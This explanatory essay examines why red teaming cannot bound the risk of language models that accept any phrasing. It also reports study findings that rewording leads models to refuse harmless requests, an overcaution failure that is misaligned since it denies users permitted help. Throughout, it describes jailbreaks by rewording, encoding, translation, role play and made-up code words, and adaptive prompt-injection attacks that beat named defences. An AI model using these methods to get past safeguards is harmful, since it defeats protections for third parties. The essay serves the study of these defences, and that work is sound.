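# The limits of red teaming as a safety method when any request can be rephrased

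## What is red teaming, and what is it asked to show?

Red teaming means attacking a system, by hand or by machine, to find its failures before others do. Armies and computer-security teams used it first. Developers of large language models took it up in the early 2020s to find faults they could fix and to gather evidence for the safety reports that accompany new models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text a person gives it; assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models with further training. These systems accept ordinary language, which has many ways of asking for the same thing, so testers can try only a small part of what users might type. People disagree about how much such partial testing can establish.

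### How developers protect a model, and how users get past

A prompt is the text that a user gives a model. It has no required form and can be a question, a long set of instructions or a pasted document. Most prompts are harmless, but some ask for help that the developer does not want the model to give, such as with a biological weapon or with breaking into a computer network. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from giving dangerous help, and a large commercial model usually has several.

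One safeguard is trained into the model. After the initial training on text, developers train the model further on human judgments of its answers, so that it tends to produce the kind of answer people rated highly. This stage includes refusal training, which teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Developers add other safeguards around the model. A classifier, which is either a separate model or a reading of the main model's internal signals, checks prompts or answers and flags those that look dangerous. Developers also monitor use over longer periods and can close an account if they see a pattern of misuse. Access limits restrict who may use a model, for instance by checking users' identities.

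The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey guided by more than 100 experts, uses the term "defence in depth" for layering several safeguards so that an attacker must get past all of them. It compares this to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together greatly reduce infections although none of them works every time. The report also notes that users can sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps that look innocent individually.

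A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Many jailbreaks reframe a request, which means putting the same request in other terms by renaming the thing in question, translating or encoding the request, or moving it into a different setting. Most well-known techniques no longer work on the leading models, according to Bengio and colleagues, but attackers keep finding new ones. How well a product resists jailbreaks depends heavily on who made it. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison published in August by the testing organisation FAR.AI, covers widely accessible jailbreaks aimed at two areas where developers have worked hardest on safeguards, mass-casualty weapons and offensive hacking. Some systems resisted the families of jailbreak that FAR.AI tried, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

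### From war games to chatbots

*Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) traces the name "red teaming" to Cold War simulations run by the United States military in the 1960s, in which one side played the Soviet Union to anticipate its moves. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, follow the practice from there into cybersecurity, where red teams stage break-ins to find flaws in an organisation's defences, and then into AI. Two papers from 2022 did much to define the term for language models.

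*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) begins with Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which the company took down after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual messages to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse, but not this one. Human testers are expensive and can think of only a limited number of attacks, so the researchers, most of them at DeepMind, had a language model write the tests. They gave it a one-line prompt that began a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million different questions. They then put these questions to a chatbot with 280 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and a classifier marked 3.7 per cent of the answers, or 18,444, as offensive.

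They then trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for questions that drew offensive answers. The most aggressive version had by far the highest attack success rate (the share of attempts that a stated judging rule counts as successful), at more than 40 per cent. But its questions were much less varied. 78 per cent of them contained the word "invisible", because asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often drew offensive answers. A red-team score alone therefore does not distinguish one weak spot found many times from many weak spots found once.

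For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic recruited 324 crowdworkers in the United States, who made 38,961 attacks on chatbots of three sizes, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Each size came in four types: a plain model, a model prompted with examples of good conduct, a model that generated sixteen answers and offered only the least harmful, and a model trained on human feedback. The workers held open-ended conversations and, at every turn, chose the more harmful of two candidate replies. The researchers trained a scoring model on the choices from one set of conversations and used its scores to build the last two types, which were better protected than the others.

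The chatbots trained on human feedback grew harder to attack as they grew larger, while the other types showed no clear trend with size. All of the protected types still gave some harmful replies, though it was not always obvious which replies were harmful. When reviewers reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated the attacks again, their agreement with each other and with the original attacker was 0.32 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It was 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no.

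### Three forms of attack, and the cycle they feed

Both of these studies generated new attacks. It takes less work to use a fixed test set, a list of prewritten attack prompts that testers run unchanged on each model. In the comparison by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, the widely used sets range from 500 attack strings in AdvBench to about 2,400 test cases in HarmBench and 30,207 question-answer pairs in BeaverTails. Fixed sets are convenient for comparing models or checking that an update has not broken anything, but their prompts do not adapt to what the model does.

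In a human campaign, by contrast, people talk to the model and change course when it refuses. An attack that changes in response to how the target and its defences behave is called an adaptive attack. Results from Ganguli and colleagues suggest that adaptation can make a difference. Earlier work with fixed prompts had found that showing a model examples of good conduct was surprisingly effective at reducing toxic output, but against live attackers, models shown those examples did no better than models without them. The researchers tentatively suggest that the fixed prompts were less hostile than a person in conversation.

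Automated search is meant to provide some of that flexibility at machine scale. Perez and colleagues had to train their attacking model separately, or give it a new prompt, for each kind of target behaviour. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes a small model, Qwen3-8B, trained to write attacks for new goals stated in plain language. The weak point is now judging which attacks succeeded. In that work a language model or an off-the-shelf detector did the judging, though the researchers would have preferred human experts. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports experiments that mainly used one attacking model against five target models, with a single further model as judge, and lists the reliance on one judge among its main limitations. An attack success rate depends on the judge's rule for success, so a different judge would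 have produced a different number.

In every form of red teaming, the red team finds a failure, the developer patches it, and the red team tries again. The developer might patch it by training the model on that attack and similar ones, or by adjusting a classifier. Bengio and colleagues call this a game of "cat and mouse" that continues because developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it. One crowd-sourced effort they cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. That is a lot of training material, and it also indicates how many failures there were to find.

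### Finding failures and bounding the risk

Red teaming works as a search for failures. A single jailbreak that produces dangerous instructions proves that the model can produce them, and the developer can then work on a fix. Perez and colleagues identified practical repairs to their chatbot, including particular examples to remove from its training data.

Developers also use red teaming to support the claim that a model is safe enough to release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, describes laboratories presenting test results this way in safety reports and press releases. Several companies' safety policies call for an assessment of the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, or for a safety case, which is a structured argument from evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Red teaming often supplies part of the evidence. But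 the claim that a model is safe enough requires an upper bound on risk, which is a justified statement that the remaining failure rate is no higher than some figure. A list of failures or repairs, however long, does not provide that bound.

Red teaming is like checking a garden hedge for gaps that a dog could escape through. If the owner finds two gaps and blocks them, the check was worth doing, but whether the dog stays in the garden depends on the gaps she missed. If she checks again and finds nothing, she has some evidence that the hedge is secure. How much depends on how closely she looked and whether she looked from the dog's height. The dog needs only one gap, and will use it every day once it finds it.

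That last habit separates security from ordinary reliability. The National Academies' *Computers at Risk* (1991) makes this point about software in general. In many programs it is reasonable to tolerate a rare flaw, assuming that one occurrence does not make the next more likely. That assumption fails for security flaws, because whoever discovers one tells other attackers. A jailbreak that one prompt in a million would find by chance can be in wide use within days of its discovery.

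With enough patience, the owner could test every foot of the hedge. In software, testing every case soon becomes impractical, as the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra showed in *Notes on Structured Programming*. His university had a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. Trying all 2^54 possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, would take more than 10,000 years at some tens of microseconds each. A tester can therefore only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that programmers can use testing "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence".

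He thought people could still trust a multiplier if they reasoned from its structure instead of treating it as a black box, and the rest of his text is about writing programs that permit such reasoning. This is mostly not possible for language models at present. According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers cannot yet scale mathematical proofs of safety to large models, and methods for interpreting a model's internal computations are not in common use and have not been shown to compete with other kinds of evaluation. That leaves sampling, which misses whole classes of attack. Ganguli and colleagues observed no requests for malicious computer code among their 38,961 attacks, although the models had trained partly on code. In their own informal tests, they also found that asking a model to play a malevolent character worked, but the crowdworkers' data contained no attacks of that type. They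 describe the space of possible harms as "unknown and unbounded".

Dijkstra's remark has its critics. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that testing does prove a function correct if its set of inputs is finite and every one is tried. (Prompts are also finite in number, since every model has a maximum input length, but there are far too many to try them all.) Lecture slides from the University of Washington call the remark "accurate, but largely immaterial". Engineers test to build confidence, even where lives depend on the result, and on this view the useful question is how to make the testing more rigorous.

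Critics of red teaming for language models argue that it cannot set an upper bound on risk for any system that accepts any phrasing. Testers try some wordings of a dangerous request, but an attacker can choose another, and nothing guarantees that a model that refused the first will refuse the second. On this view, a clean result, meaning an exercise that found no failure of the kind it looked for, is evidence of little beyond how the model responds to the wordings tested. Perez and colleagues claimed only that if no test case draws a harmful answer, their method gives evidence of low risk "on the distribution of tested cases".

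Some defenders reply that red teaming can provide partial evidence of safety. Kaur, for example, argues that clean results can support claims about common harms, though not about very rare ones. Others think critics are wrong to ask for a guarantee about every wording. Nobody expects a vaccine to stop every infection, and a developer with several layers of safeguards may not need such a guarantee as long as successful misuse stays difficult and rare.

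## Why can a harmful request always be put another way?

The critics' case rests on the fact that almost anything can be said in more than one way. Linguists and philosophers had theories about this long before chatbots existed, and those theories help show which parts of the case are sound.

### Finite words, unlimited sentences

A speaker knows a limited number of words and rules for combining them, but can understand a vast and perhaps infinite range of sentences, including ones nobody has used before. Linguists call this productivity. The usual explanation is compositionality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines as the principle that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its parts determine its meaning. Someone who knows "book", "thieves" and "steal", and knows how English joins nouns and verbs, can understand "book thieves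 steal" on first hearing it.

Compositionality also explains why substitution works. "Biblioklept" is a rare word for a book thief. If the parts of a sentence and their arrangement determine its meaning, then "biblioklepts steal" should mean the same as "book thieves steal". Philosophers disagree about the details, and on a weaker version of the principle, the two sentences could differ in meaning even though their subjects mean the same. The choices for each word multiply, so a request with ten content words, each with two usable synonyms, has 3^10 or 59,049 versions even if the grammar stays the same. Many of them would sound odd, but a reader would understand most of them.

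Dictionaries contain a limited number of synonyms, but anyone can add a word by defining it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on definitions describes stipulative definitions, in which a speaker gives a term a meaning without any commitment to how people have used it before.

Suppose a bakery has trained its AI assistant to keep the recipe for its plum cake secret. A customer asks for the recipe, and the assistant refuses. The customer then says that "bicycle" will now mean the plum cake, "wheels" will mean eggs and "the garage" will mean the oven, and asks how many wheels the bicycle needs and how long to leave it in the garage. This is still a question about the cake, although none of its words relate to baking. If the bakery adds "bicycle" to a list of forbidden words, the customer can switch to "piano". The customer could also drop the code and ask for a scene in a novel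 where the baker dictates the recipe to an apprentice, a history of how the bakery made the cake in 1950, a model answer for a catering exam, or the recipe in Welsh.

In *The unthinkable and the ineffable*, Pruss (2025) argues that if a person can single out one fact in thought, we can stipulate that a made-up sentence such as "Xyzzies" has that fact as its content. The argument would not apply to any fact that nobody can think about without also thinking about others, because nothing would tie the new sentence to that fact in particular. Harmful requests don't fall under this exception, because the attacker has already put the request into words once.

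In the 1970s, the philosopher Jerrold Katz made a much broader claim, the effability principle, which holds that any natural language can express any proposition. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning* maintains that nobody can prove this, that a single counterexample would refute it, and that every attempt to find one has failed. Enos (2022), in *Philosophy and Translatability*, is more doubtful. Linguists have reported that Nez Perce has no way to express "must", that traditional Warlpiri has no numbers and that Pirahã has no word for "all". Enos thinks the proposed counterexamples seriously undermine Katz's exact formulation of a related idea, that any sentence has an equivalent in every other language, although the evidence is often hard to interpret. In the end, he doubts that the question is well posed, partly because nobody can say precisely where one language stops and another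 begins.

An attacker can ignore most of this dispute because they only need to get the point across, as the bakery's customer does. Enos calls a speaker's ability to do this "communicability", and it can involve any means, including drawings, metaphors and shared knowledge. He distinguishes it from translatability, which requires a sentence with the same meaning, though he finds the distinction hard to maintain.

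### The precedent of censorship

People evaded human censors and keyword filters this way long before they tried it on language models. TikTok users write "unalive" to avoid words for killing and suicide. On the Chinese network Weibo, users replace censored words with homophones, words that sound the same or nearly the same. Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert (2015), in *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions*, automated the practice. Their program chose among possible homophones at random, so the same keyword did not always get the same replacement. They used it to alter posts that Weibo had already censored, and the new versions stayed up about three times as long as the originals. Most of the native speakers they tested understood 99 per cent of the altered posts.

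The homophones also appear in innocent posts, so Weibo could not simply ban them all. The researchers estimated that keeping up would take the censors another 15 hours of human labour per day for each keyword. A person can still catch a disguised post by reading it for its meaning, but this is slow. The participants in the study had no key and recovered the missing words from context, which a language model can also do.

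### Why a general model is exposed

A keyword filter fails on the altered posts because it does not understand them, whereas a language model can fail because it understands even terms that its users make up. A useful assistant needs this ability, since people often define terms for innocent reasons. A lawyer may write "the Supplier" to mean a certain company, and a programmer may use "x" for a customer's age. But the same ability lets the model follow the customer's talk of bicycles and garages, whether or not its refusal training contained anything similar.

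*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), an early and influential account of why refusal training fails, identifies two causes, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Objectives compete because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. A prompt can make these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean breaking an instruction the model has been strongly trained to follow. Generalization is mismatched because a model's initial training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model understands some inputs that it has never learned to refuse.

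Researchers tried 30 jailbreak methods on three models of the time, using 32 harmful requests drawn from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red teaming. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3 per cent of the requests. When they wrote the requests in a standard computer encoding and asked for answers in the same encoding, it answered 34 per cent. GPT-4's greater capability made it easier to attack in this way. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3 per cent of the encoded requests, mostly because it could not read them, and 91 per cent of its replies were too confused to classify.

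Claude v1.3 refused every role-play attack, and there is some evidence that Anthropic had trained it against harmful role play, but it still failed against other methods. When an attacker could try 28 of the methods on each request, at least one worked for every request on every model. The researchers counted any on-topic answer as a success and did not check whether the content was accurate. They concluded that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, which they called "safety-capability parity", because otherwise the model will be able to interpret requests that its safeguards cannot.

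These results are now dated because developers have since trained against many such tricks, but the general explanation has held up better. *Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 120 papers on red teaming and traces the attack strategies to the abilities that make models useful, such as completing text, following instructions and transferring knowledge between domains or languages. It describes attacking a model as a search through a "vast language space".

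Only mismatched generalization directly concerns rewording. An attack that exploits competing objectives adds new instructions to the request and may greatly change its meaning. A safeguard that understood every possible wording would still have to resist such attacks.

Most software avoids the problem by accepting very few kinds of input. A booking form that takes a date as eight digits will reject "the Tuesday after Easter", though a person would understand it. A tester can learn from the form's specification which inputs are valid and what each one means, then sort them into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. Dijkstra's multiplier had too many inputs to test, but nobody doubted which numbers an input stood for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a similar contrast for grammar. The designers of a programming language stipulate its syntax, which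 anyone can then look up, whereas learning the syntax of a natural language takes empirical research, and no document lists all the ways to ask for even a plum cake recipe.

### Do refusals survive a change of wording?

If a model's refusals depended only on what a request means, rewording it would make no difference. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a definition. It pairs prompts that have the same core meaning and are equally harmful, such as an English instruction and its Welsh translation. A system is safe across a pair if a safe response to one prompt guarantees a safe response to the other. The researchers acknowledge that there is no universal standard for measuring how close two prompts are in meaning, so in practice someone has to judge whether a given transformation preserves the meaning.

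Researchers tested models by splitting the same text over several messages, moving it into images and translating it into languages that are rare in training data. One of their datasets contains 4,136 harmful instructions in six versions each. Models from the GPT-4 and Claude 3 generation behaved more safely on some versions than on others, although the content was the same.

Later studies have found that much smaller changes can matter. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) rewrote each of 100 harmful commands in seven other grammatical forms, including statements, questions and passives. They tried every version ten times on each of 16 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and counted a version as successful if at least one of the ten answers was harmful. In every model, the most effective form succeeded more often than the plain command,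 by between 15 and 71 percentage points. The larger model had the bigger gap in three of the eight model families, so size was not a reliable protection.

The models' internal signals suggest that failure to detect harm was not the only reason they answered harmful requests. In the three models that Klerings and colleagues describe most fully, a simple probe that used these signals to tell harmful requests from harmless ones was right about 70 per cent of the time. That accuracy is modest, but it held steady across grammatical forms, while refusal rates varied widely. In a small version of Google's Gemma 2, the researchers then strengthened an internal signal associated with commands. The model refused every harmful request in the other forms that it had previously answered, compared with about 18 per cent when they strengthened signals chosen at random. Strengthening the command signal also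 made it refuse roughly half or more of the harmless but suspicious-looking requests it had been answering. Its refusals evidently depended partly on harm and partly on whether the request looked like a command.

The likely source is the training data. In three public datasets used to turn raw models into assistants, between 59 and 87 per cent of prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset and the stage of training. Klerings and colleagues tested this explanation by training a model. When the refusals in its training data all responded to commands, the model refused every harmful command, but the most effective other grammatical form succeeded on 85 per cent of requests. When they varied the grammar of the same safety examples, that figure fell to 8 per cent, but the success rate of plain commands rose from 0 to 23 per cent. The researchers suggest this was because the training data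 now contained fewer refusals of commands, while the rest of the training still taught the model to obey them. The experiment used only a tenth of the original dataset, and the effect may weaken with more data.

Changing a single word can affect whether a model refuses. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They collected harmless prompts that the models wrongly refused and replaced one word in each with a synonym, which lowered refusals by 3 to 28 percentage points, depending on the model. Replacing a word that their method had marked as unimportant changed refusals by at most 2 points. They also added one unrelated but alarming word to the end of harmful prompts that all the models had answered, which raised refusals by 10 to 49 points. Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even on prompts where, in a separate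 chat, it could reliably identify the added word as the one that did not belong. The researchers chose which words to replace with synonyms by reading internal signals that an attacker of a commercial product cannot see. But they wrote the new prompts only once, and the same texts lowered refusals in all eight models.

The evidence on commercial models is more mixed. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) put 370 harmful requests to five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer the strongest available. Each request came in its original English wording, as a paraphrase, in Chinese, in a mixture of the two languages and as an indirect question. No single wording was the most dangerous for all five models. When a rewording had a statistically clear effect, it usually made the model safer.

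But different requests failed in different wordings. Depending on the model, between 5 and 13 per cent of the requests got a safe response in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave unsafe answers to 14.9 per cent of requests in the original wording and to 27.8 per cent in at least one of the five wordings. Chance does not seem to explain this, because when Zhou and colleagues put the original wording to two of the models five times, no safe result turned into an unsafe one. Changes in the meaning of the requests also explain little of it. A judging model found the harmful intent intact in 92 to 94 per cent of the paraphrases and translations, though in only 82 per cent of the indirect questions. Leaving out the rewordings that changed the intent lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's figure only from 27.8 to 25.9 per cent.

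For between 6 and 18 per cent of harmless requests, the models answered the original wording but refused another. Rewording could therefore lead the models to refuse harmless requests as well as to answer harmful ones.

Rewording helped attackers less in this study than it would have if success in one wording had been independent of success in the others. In that case, between 26 and 58 per cent of the harmful requests would have succeeded at least once, but 12 to 28 per cent did. A model that refused a request in one wording was therefore more likely than chance would predict to refuse it in another. Part of this overlap may come from the method, since three of the four rewordings went through the same translation software.

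Classifiers can be uneven in the same way. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports a test of Llama Guard 3, which scores the safety of a model's answer from 0 to 1, on refusals that differed only in style. A safe refusal should score close to 1 however it is worded. The average scores were all above 0.95, but for some prompts, rewording the refusal changed the score by more than 0.9.

### The argument in four steps

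The critics' argument runs as follows:

1. A red team tests a finite number of phrasings of a harmful request.
2. The model understands an unbounded number of other phrasings as the same request.
3. How a safeguard treats the phrasings in the test does not settle how it treats the rest.
4. So passing the test sets no upper bound on the risk.

Hardly anyone disputes step 1. It is also hard to say what share of the possibilities any test covers. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, argued in February 2026, when it introduced a new classification of jailbreaks, that each attack mechanism can take many surface forms and that testers who rely on informal collections of attacks have trouble justifying their coverage claims to auditors.

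Step 2 needs some qualification. Prompt length is limited, so "unbounded" means "far too many to test". The model also has to be able to interpret the phrasing, and GPT-3.5 Turbo could not interpret encoded text. Some rewordings also lose part of the request. For example, a request reworded as a novelist's scene about a baker may produce no usable quantities. These limits rule out many rewordings, but far more remain than any red team could try, and the number grows as models become able to interpret more phrasings.

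The argument depends on step 3. Suppose that a safeguard's decision depended only on a prompt's meaning, so that its decision on a prompt x was some function f(m(x)), where m(x) is the meaning of x. If two prompts x and y had the same meaning, then m(x) = m(y), and the safeguard would have to treat them alike. One test would cover all 59,049 versions of the ten-word request, along with the versions about bicycles and the ones in Welsh. Steps 1 and 2 would still be true but would no longer matter. The red team would still have many different harmful requests to check, but it would not need to test different phrasings of each one. Kaur calls this kind of robustness "structural safety", in contrast to "behavioral safety", which is only the refusal of particular formulations.

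The experiments on grammar, synonyms and translation show that refusal training had not produced structural safety in the tested models. This establishes step 3 for those models if "does not settle" means "does not guarantee". The stronger reading, that the tested phrasings reveal nothing about the others, does not fit the evidence. Zhou and colleagues' results overlapped across wordings, so a refusal in one was some evidence of a refusal in another.

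The conclusion in step 4 requires a claim between these two readings, namely that the evidence from tested phrasings is too weak to support a figure for the rest. Kaur describes how that can happen. Suppose a model's failures all lie in a group of prompts that testers almost never sample but actual users send almost all the time. The test then finds no failures, while the failure rate in use is close to 100 per cent. To rule this out, a developer must also assume some link between the prompts in the test and the prompts in use. That assumption may be reasonable for ordinary customers, who do not choose their words to defeat a safeguard, but it is much harder to defend for attackers, who keep rewording until they find something the developer missed.

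Most replies to the argument attack step 3. Developers who train a model on the failures that red teams find rely on that training to work on phrasings nobody has tried. Other developers build classifiers meant to judge a request's content whatever its wording. Broomfield and colleagues propose having a model rewrite each prompt as a plain English instruction before deciding whether to answer it, and they report that this led to significantly more refusals of harmful prompts without extra refusals of harmless ones. This method works only if the rewriting model understands the prompt at least as well as the model that would answer it, so they recommend using one at least as capable. Some theorists, by contrast, have tried to prove that step 3 holds for every possible safeguard.

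The statistical reply addresses step 4. A clean result does bound the failure rate for prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. With a good enough assumption linking those prompts to real use, we can also use that bound to infer something about failures there.

Some defenders accept all four steps but deny that they settle whether a model is safe enough to release. A developer can make it slow and expensive to find a phrasing that works, or close the accounts of people who keep looking for one. It can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. An assistant that never learned the bakery's recipe can't reveal it, though it may understand what the customer means by a bicycle.

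## Does patching the failures that are found make the rest rarer?

Developers who train a model against one jailbreak hope to stop others too. If they succeed, step 3 of the critics' argument is too strong, and each round of red teaming leaves attackers with less to find. Security researchers debated a similar question about ordinary software in the 2000s, with years of records to draw on.

### Few flaws or many

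Suppose an attacker making random attempts gets past a model's safeguards once in every 100 tries. The model might have 10 flaws, each of which a random attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting. It might instead have 10,000 flaws that are each a thousand times harder to hit, and the attacker would see the same success rate.

A red team finds eight flaws and the developer patches them. If the model started with 10, two remain, and an attacker needs 500 attempts on average to find one. If it started with 10,000, then 9,992 remain, and the attacker still needs about 100 attempts. The red team must keep searching to learn which kind of model it has. A ninth flaw will take about five times as long to find as the first did if the model started with 10, and about as long as the first if it started with 10,000.

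Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* applied this kind of test to real software in 2004. Using a public index maintained by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Rescorla counted the security holes reported in each quarter after one release each of Windows NT, Solaris, FreeBSD and Red Hat Linux. If fixing holes was leaving fewer to find, the counts should have fallen. Regressions showed no statistically significant fall for any of the four. A further test found a decline only at the very end of each series, where the records were incomplete.

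Rescorla also grouped holes by the year they entered the software. Of the years from 1997 to 2000, only 1999 showed a clear decline. Pooling all the data exaggerated any decline, and even then the estimated time for half the holes to be found was between two and a half and three and a half years (the paper gives both figures). Rescorla could not rule out that the supply of holes was constant, but that is weaker than evidence that it was. The FreeBSD release had only 39 reported holes, few enough that a modest decline could easily go unnoticed.

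The paper also argued that publishing security flaws may do more harm than good, because attackers learn of them and many users are slow to install the fix. That argument applies poorly to an AI model on the developer's own servers, which the developer can patch for everyone at once without announcing anything. The paper's more relevant point is that a fix prevents an attack only if some attacker would otherwise have found the same flaw. If a red team fixes eight of 10 equally findable flaws, there is an 80 per cent chance that the flaw an attacker would have found next is one of them. If it fixes eight of 10,000, the chance is 0.08 per cent. A critic on a mailing list objected from experience that people tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study.

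Ozment and Schechter answered Rescorla in *Milk or Wine* in 2006, with more careful data on a single system. They thought the public index made many holes look newer than they were, so they went through old versions of OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers had long made security a priority, to find when each of 140 holes had entered the code. Of these, 87 were already there when the study period began. Over seven and a half years, reports of these old holes fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Using the only one of seven statistical models that fitted the data acceptably, they estimated that about two thirds of the old holes had been found by the end. But progress was slow, and half of the old holes that people reported had gone unreported for at least 2.6 years.

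Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD partly because its developers are careful about security. If its security holes were not running out, those in less careful projects presumably were not either. They found a decline, which is weaker evidence about other software than finding no decline would have been. They also had no measure of how hard people were looking, so some of the decline could be due to people losing interest. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, later extended the OpenBSD record to 22 years and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. Both became more secure, although the researchers concluded that today's developers do not necessarily write more secure code. Patching can reduce the number of old holes while each new version adds others.

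The two findings may also describe different parts of the same set of flaws. Rescorla thought it likely that some holes are obvious enough for several people to find, while a large remainder hardly shrinks. Suppose the model in the example has eight flaws that each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting, plus 2,000 that are a thousand times harder to hit. The attacker again succeeds about once in 100 attempts. Patching the eight easy flaws raises that to 500 attempts. Patching eight of the obscure ones then raises it only to 502, so a developer who had seen only the first round of patches would greatly overestimate the effect of the second.

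### How far does one patch reach?

A software patch often fixes a single flaw, but training a model or classifier on examples of one attack can also change how it treats similar attacks. If the 10,000 flaws belonged to ten families and each patch fixed a whole family, ten patches would fix them all. The critics would still be right about the number of possible phrasings, but that number would matter much less.

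In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a defence can learn from one successful example of each of six known kinds of jailbreak. They used three models, GPT-4o and two small open ones, each with a separate classifier that checked incoming prompts. For each kind of jailbreak, a language model made 1,000 attempts to imitate the example with other harmful requests, and the researchers trained the classifier on the results together with harmless prompts.

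The attack success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 on new attacks of the same kinds. It fell by a factor of more than 15 on variants of each kind that the researchers had held back, such as one that disguised the request in a different code. The classifier blocked only slightly more harmless prompts than before.

Training the classifier on the full set of imitations, rather than only on the original examples, cut the average success rate across both sets of attacks from 12 per cent to about 1.3 per cent. Peng and colleagues also had a language model write text-matching rules, a more elaborate version of a keyword filter. The rules worked well on the familiar attacks but lost more of their effect on the variants than the classifier did. So the classifier had probably learned something about each kind of attack beyond its typical wording.

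This is further evidence that tested phrasings reveal something about untested ones. But all the variants came from families already used to retrain the classifier, so the experiment did not test it on a seventh family. The researchers also chose the variants beforehand, and nobody studied the retrained classifier to look for a way around it. The researchers acknowledge that attackers who know the method may be able to exploit it. They also think rapid response may be inadequate where a single answer could cause great harm, since the developer learns of the attack only after it has worked.

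The models in that study are old, but developers still have reason to use the idea. The *AI Security Leaderboard* recommends a larger version, in which a program combines known techniques into possibly millions of prompts for building safeguards. Broader training can also have drawbacks, as when Klerings and colleagues' model began to answer some plainly worded harmful commands.

Some evidence also comes from commercial models. 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and tests each new model against its catalogue of known ones. Hall (2026) reports in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* that 130 jailbreaks from the catalogue worked on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model before 0DIN had finished testing.

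0DIN trades in such findings, and the article advertises its scanning product. The company therefore has little reason to understate how many attacks work, which makes the fall more believable, but it has an obvious reason to stress that the count has not reached zero. The counts are hard to interpret because Hall doesn't give the size of the catalogue or the rule for deciding whether a jailbreak worked. FAR.AI counted only universal jailbreaks, which it defined as succeeding on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one dangerous domain, and it found none on Opus 4.8. Many of 0DIN's 91 may therefore work only on particular requests.

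### What happens when the attacker adapts?

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) put 12 defences through a much harder test. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or message that a model reads while working for somebody else. The attacker's goal is different, but the defender faces a similar difficulty, because an attacker can word a hidden instruction in as many ways as a request.

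Attackers' reported success rates against most of the defences had been near zero. The designers had typically tested them with attacks written in advance, or with general-purpose attack programs that were not adapted to the defence. Nasr and colleagues instead built attacks that proposed a wording, scored the system's response and used the score to propose a better wording. In some tests, the attacker was a language model that improved through reinforcement learning. In others, a language model revised the most promising attempts from earlier rounds.

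The table gives the results for seven prompt-injection defences on two underlying models. The fixed attack was one standard template. The adaptive attack could query the system up to 800 times per test case, and a case counted as a success if any attempt worked.

| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
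| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. The next four are classifiers that look for injected instructions. MELON runs the model a second time on a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions.

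The results for GPT-5 Mini show most clearly how a fixed test can mislead. The fixed template never worked on it, even with no defence in place, so a red team that stopped there would have found no failures. The adaptive attack succeeded in three quarters of the cases. Some defences reduced that share, to about half with Spotlighting or PIGuard, but none brought it close to zero.

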